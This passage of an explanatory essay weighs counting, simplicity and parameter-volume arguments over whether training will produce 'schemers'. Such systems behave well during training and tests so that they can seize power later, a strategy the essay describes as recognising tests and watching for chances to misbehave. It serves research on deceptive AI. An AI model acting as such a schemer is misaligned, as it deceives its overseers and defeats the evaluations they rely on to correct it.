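The coin agent's mistake was easy to see. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) considers a case that would be harder to detect. Carlsmith uses "schemer" to mean an AI system that behaves well in training to help itself or other AI systems gain power later. He assumes a system that makes plans to achieve goals and understands that it is in training. His "strict counting argument" runs roughly as follows.

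1. A system that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward. If training rewards gold coins, the system has to value gold coins, something closely tied to them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. Whether it wants paperclips, staples or happiness, it has a reason to do well in training and pursue that goal afterwards.
3. Among the possible systems that earn a high reward, there are therefore more schemers than non-schemers.
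4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Premise 2 requires scheming to be a good strategy. Behaving well has to protect the system's goal from further training, and the system has to have a reasonable chance of gaining power later. Carlsmith doubts that either is certain.

He doesn't endorse the step from 3 to 4 either. It would be valid if training were equally likely to produce each individual system, but training may favour one kind of system over another. Similarly, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still eat at a Mexican restaurant if he prefers Mexican food. If we don't know his preferences, it isn't clear how much the ratio should affect our guess about where he eats. Carlsmith also notes that training is very selective. Even if there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, a hundred training steps that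 each ruled out half of the remaining goals could cancel this numerical advantage.

He gives more weight to a looser version, the hazy counting argument.

1. There seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer and still earn a high reward.
2. So unless we have some further reason to think that training won't produce a schemer, we should take the possibility seriously.

He endorses this argument, though he calls it "not especially principled". After weighing it against other considerations, he puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for systems that pursue goals and know they are in training.

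The simplicity argument takes a view about what training prefers.

1. Training favours simpler systems, for instance because a simpler goal needs fewer parameters, which leaves more of them free for earning reward.
2. Almost any long-term goal will do for a schemer, so some of the goals open to it are probably very simple.
3. A non-schemer's goal has to match what training rewards, so it may have to be more complex.
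4. Training therefore favours schemers.

The volume argument would support premise 1 in a different way if simpler goals also take up more parameter settings. In 2022 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, presented a version of the simplicity argument that measured how simple a kind of system is by how many possible systems belong to it, which makes simplicity and counting almost the same thing. Carlsmith accepts that simplicity favours schemers, other things being equal, but thinks the effect is small. If a model with a trillion parameters uses 1 per cent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes a million parameters, or a millionth of the model, so a simpler goal saves very little.

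He thinks a schemer's extra reasoning probably outweighs the parameters saved by its simpler goal. The schemer has to work out that it should do well in training, and keep checking whether it is time to act. If a model can perform 10,000 steps in a row and working out that it should do well in training takes ten, that uses 0.1 per cent of the available steps, a thousand times the share of parameters that the simpler goal saves.

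### The same argument applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that an argument of the same form wrongly predicts that trained networks will overfit, when in fact they usually generalise. The argument is that networks should overfit because there are more ways to overfit than to generalise. A network must compute a fairly specific function to generalise, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything outside its training data.

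They illustrate this with an experiment by Caballero and colleagues, who trained a network to add two numbers of up to four digits. Each number can be anything from 0 to 9,999, so there are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. The number of functions from problems to answers is

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 10^430,100,828

The training data contained 992 problems. A function that gets all of these right can still give any answer to each of the others, so the number of functions that fit is

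19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 10^430,096,561

The training data therefore shorten the number of possible functions, which has 430 million digits, by only about 4,267 digits. Hardly any of the remaining functions can add. Belrose and Pope found that the share with more than 50 per cent accuracy on new problems was too small for their software to calculate, but we can estimate its logarithm. If we test each function on all the remaining problems, the share is roughly one in 10^185,000,000. The network generalised, even though a learner that picked with equal probability among the functions that fit the training data would have no realistic chance of learning to add.

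They conclude that counting arguments are unreliable here because such arguments depend on the principle of indifference. They extend the objection to the hazy argument, because there also seem to be many ways for a network to overfit, a possibility many researchers once took seriously. They put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

### Counting settings instead of functions

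The addition example gives every function equal weight, which is the assumption that makes learning impossible in the no-free-lunch theorem. A commenter on the essay replied that we should count parameter settings instead, because simpler functions have more of them. Counting this way no longer predicts overfitting.

A random setting that computes something unrelated to addition has about a one in 19,999^992 chance, or one in 10^4,267, of getting all 992 training problems right. If the settings that compute addition make up a much larger share than this, they will outnumber the settings that fit by luck, and guess and check will usually find a network that can add. A share of one in 10^4,267 corresponds to a description of about 14,000 bits, and a program for addition is far shorter. This doesn't prove that addition's share is large enough, because a simple function may have a much smaller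 share than its program length suggests. But addition's share could be far below that estimate and still be large enough.

This also answers Belrose and Pope's parody of the simplicity argument. They suggest that overfitting should count as simpler than generalising, because an overfitted network could give the same answer to every problem outside the training data. But its function would still have to treat the 992 training problems differently. Unless those problems follow a pattern, it takes about 18,000 bits to specify which 992 of the 100 million they are. "Add the numbers" is therefore a much shorter description than "add the numbers if the problem is on this list, and otherwise answer 0".

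The overfitting example refutes arguments that count each function equally, but not arguments that count parameter settings. It still weakens the strict argument about scheming, which counts goals regardless of how many parameter settings produce each one. Another commenter on the essay asks what counting contributes once we weight each possibility by its simplicity. The number matters because many improbable possibilities can together have a high probability, but we also need to know the weights.

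### What good test results show about goals

Carlsmith answered the essay by extending the example of Bob. Suppose the town also has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and we learn that Bob went golfing. It was still reasonable beforehand to think he might well go to the cinema, and his choice is weak evidence about where he eats. Similarly, the fact that networks don't overfit need not be much evidence about whether they scheme. Carlsmith accepts that it would be if someone could identify a property that training favours, and that networks which generalise have but schemers lack. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but we would still have to work out whether schemers are simpler.

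Overfitting is also easier to detect by testing than scheming is. An overfitted network gives wrong answers to new addition problems, so a successful test rules out nearly all overfitted networks. A schemer answers new problems of the same kind correctly because doing so serves its purpose, so the test doesn't rule out schemers that recognise it as a test.

More training examples don't help much either. They eliminate functions that have fitted so far by luck, but a competent schemer doesn't fit by luck, so further examples of the same kind leave its share of the parameter volume that fits the data about the same. Whether schemers or non-schemers have more volume then depends almost entirely on the prior over functions.

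The coin experiments provide some evidence on the other side. When the coin was placed at random in a few per cent of the training levels, the agents largely learned to seek it, even though an enormous number of strange policies also fit those levels, such as seeking the coin only in positions where it had appeared before. We would expect this result if training favours simpler policies, and it shows that a preference for simple functions can extend to behaviour we describe in terms of goals. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because a CoinRun agent does not represent the fact that it is in training.

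Belrose and Pope also argue more directly that the inductive bias of networks disfavours scheming. Networks tend to compute functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour a lot in response to subtle signs that it can now get away with misbehaving. This argument is at least about policies, which researchers can test. But trained networks also learn sharp distinctions when these are useful, and a capable system may already have to tell tests from real situations for other reasons. It is therefore unclear how strongly the bias counts against scheming.

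### Whether a goal is a separate part

Belrose and Pope consider one way to defend equal weight on goals without accepting equal weight on functions. It relies on Michael Huemer's proposal to apply the principle of indifference only to the facts that explain the others. If a network stored its goal in one part and used separate machinery to pursue whatever goal that part contained, the goal would explain the network's behaviour, and one could give equal weight to every possible goal. Belrose and Pope use the term "goal realism" for the view that goals explain behaviour in this way.

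They prefer goal reductionism, the view that a network learns many habits for particular situations, and that people attribute a goal to it when that goal neatly summarises its behaviour. One of their reasons is that a separate slot for goals would be wasteful. To pursue any goal that might appear in the slot, the network would have to keep information that is useless for its actual task, and it couldn't use shortcuts that work only for that task.

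They also argue that we may not be able to predict what a system will do from finding something inside it that looks like a goal. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model suggests plans and a second network picks the one that looks least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With more and more suggestions to choose from, the system would find plans that happen to get an extreme score, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, rather than devise clever ways to prevent lawsuits.

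The coin agent is a real example of this kind of mismatch. It had one part that chose actions and another, called the critic, that estimated future reward and guided the first part's training. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and that the presence of a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have expected the agent to stop at the wall, but it ran through it.

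Carlsmith replied that some explanations require explicit goals. For example, someone buys a ticket to New York because she wants to go there and knows that the flight will take her. If AI systems plan the way strategic people do, their goals are more than convenient summaries. But in his report Carlsmith also thinks it quite likely that a system's goals will be "messy", meaning mixed up with its habits and skills. It could then be harder for training to turn a harmless system into a schemer, because changing its goal would mean changing much of the system.

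We can make the volume argument without settling this dispute, because each parameter setting computes one policy whether or not the network has a goal slot. We can therefore ask what share of the settings that fit the training data compute policies that would seize power given the chance. The dispute does affect how we estimate that share, because we could more easily calculate it from the number of possible goals if the network had a slot.

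### From simple goals to simple policies

Premise 2 of the volume argument compares functions, so it applies directly to policies. Applying it to goals requires a further assumption, that simple goals have simple policies. There is some connection between the two. We can write a program for a policy by combining a description of the goal, a description of the environment and a planner that tries every possible plan and picks the best. So for some constant *c*,

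K(policy) ≤ K(goal) + K(environment) + K(planner) + c

The goal and rules of chess fit on a page, and a program that searches through every continuation is also short, so the policy of perfect play has low Kolmogorov complexity. But that program would take far too long to run, and a network has only a fixed number of steps to choose a move. To play well, it needs many weights that recognise useful patterns. A simple goal can thus require a policy that only a very small fraction of a network's parameter settings produce.

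The coin game shows the same thing on a smaller scale. "Get the coin" and "keep moving right" are about equally short descriptions, and both goals require the agent to jump over obstacles. But getting the coin wherever it is takes a more complex policy, because the network must also find the coin in the picture and work out which way to go.

In the other direction, one policy can fit many goals. If we double all the rewards in a game, the best policy stays the same. If someone cares equally about every outcome, any policy at all will suit her goal. Langosco and colleagues therefore treat goals as hypotheses about behaviour:

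P(goal given behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour given goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the probability the goal had before anyone observed the behaviour. The researchers could calculate this in a small grid where the only possible goals were to reach particular squares, but they note that choosing useful starting probabilities for goals is generally hard. Someone who hopes to use volumes to find out which goals are probable may therefore need to know this already to say which settings have which goal.

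This is a problem for any argument that relies on counting goals. A schemer that wants paperclips and one that wants staples may behave identically until they gain power. We could divide the first goal further into steel paperclips, plastic paperclips and so on. Each division lengthens the list of schemer-like goals, but the same parameter settings compute these policies, so the total volume of those settings doesn't change.

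### The total volume of a class of goals

Suppose we have some way of assigning each parameter setting to exactly one goal. The volume of a class of goals is then

total volume = number of goals × average volume of each goal

The table uses invented figures to show how this works.

| Class | Number of goals | Volume of each | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simple goal | 1 | 2^(−35) | 2^(−35) |
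| Complex goals | 1,024 | 2^(−50) | 2^(−40) |
| More complex goals of the same size | about 1 million | 2^(−50) | 2^(−30) |

The 1,024 complex goals have a total volume of 2^(−40), which is 1/32 of the simple goal's volume. About a million such goals would have 32 times the simple goal's volume, and 32,768 would have the same volume. So knowing that there are more schemer-like goals, or that the intended goal is simpler than most of them, isn't enough to tell which class has more volume.

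The simplicity argument has a similar gap, because it can be about individual goals or whole classes of goals. Carlsmith suspects that when people call schemer-like goals simple, they often mean that the set of such goals is easy to hit, not that any particular one is simple. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay gives the example of a program that consists only of "the goal is", which is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness". If the shorter program takes its goal from whatever random bits come next in memory, its goal will be arbitrary. Counting the arbitrary goals one by one gives the same total as calculating from the length of the shorter program, just as surplus bits gave short programs more versions.

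Carlsmith supposes that a model has 2^50 concepts that could become its goal. Fifty bits are enough to label each one, so even at one parameter per bit, selecting a goal would take only 50 of a trillion parameters. He infers that a simpler goal would save almost nothing. That is right if simplicity matters only because it frees parameters for other work. But if the probability that training produces a goal is proportional to the goal's volume in parameter space, a goal that requires 50 particular bits is only 2^(−50) times as likely as one that leaves them free.

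Suppose that half of the 2^50 concepts would make a system scheme and only one is the intended goal. If every choice of the 50 bits is equally likely, the schemer-like goals together have 2^49 times the volume of the intended one. But schemers also need extra machinery to reason about training and to watch for opportunities. If this machinery fixes another *s* bits, their advantage falls to

2^(49 − s)

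Schemers then have more volume only if *s* is less than 49. Nobody knows the value of *s*. It may be small, because a system capable enough to be dangerous already has to plan and understand its situation, or large, because the machinery has to work reliably and stay hidden. The other numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes a goal slot that can hold any concept equally well, which Belrose and Pope reject and Carlsmith doubts.

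Volume may also matter less for goals than for simple functions, because training could settle on a goal early. Carlsmith points out that a system can't earn rewards by scheming until it understands that it is in training, so before then training probably pushes it towards something close to the intended goal. By the time scheming becomes possible, the nearest goal that earns the highest reward may be a harmless one. He isn't confident of this, since schemer-like goals could be so common that one of them is nearer. Either way, training that moves a system to the nearest suitable goal doesn't select goals in proportion to their volume, so premise 3 would fail here.

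### Measurements of policies

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended singular learning theory to reinforcement learning. In place of the loss, they use regret, which is the difference between the highest average reward that any policy in the network can earn and the average reward that a given policy earns. For an idealised Bayesian learner after *n* attempts at the task, the free energy of a region of settings with average regret *G* is roughly

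F ≈ nG + λ ln n

As before, *λ* is the learning coefficient, and the learner gives most weight to the region with the lowest *F*. Until it has made enough attempts, it can therefore give more weight to a simple policy than to a more complex one that earns more reward.

To see whether ordinary training behaves similarly, the researchers trained an agent to find cheese in a small grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the attempts and could be anywhere in the others. The agent first learned to move up or left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. Finally, it learned to go directly to the cheese. At each change, regret dropped sharply and the estimated learning coefficient rose. The agent went through simpler, less successful policies before reaching a more complex, successful one,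 as the theory predicts.

*Patterning* (2026) suggests that this may explain goal misgeneralisation, since "go to the corner" can be simpler than "go to the cheese" and almost as successful. This fits an earlier result by Langosco and colleagues, who placed the cheese at random within a small region near one corner of a maze. Going to the corner no longer worked perfectly, but their agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) makes a similar argument about human values. A rule of thumb that satisfies most training examples may need fewer effective parameters than the intended objective, with all its exceptions and fine distinctions. This is plausible, but the comparison of parameters is not based on measurement.

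If two policies never differ in training, they have the same regret, so the theory predicts that the one with the lower coefficient gains weight as *n* grows. For this idealised learner, more training of the same kind would strengthen a preference for the simpler policy, even if it was the wrong one. The theory doesn't predict whether a schemer's policy would have a lower coefficient than an honest policy.

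None of these works measures the volume of a goal or a class of goals, and no other published work seems to. Elliott and colleagues estimated coefficients for the policies that one agent passed through during training. A coefficient describes how volume shrinks around one setting, whereas the volume of a goal would include every region of settings that produce an agent pursuing that goal.

Researchers could probably measure something closer to this in the coin game by sampling parameter settings that succeed in the training levels, without using gradient descent, and counting how many still go for the coin after someone moves it. This would take a lot of computation, but it is possible because researchers can see where the character goes. It would be much harder for schemers, because the sampled systems would behave differently only when they had a real chance to gain power, and a capable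 schemer would try to behave well in any situation that might be a test.
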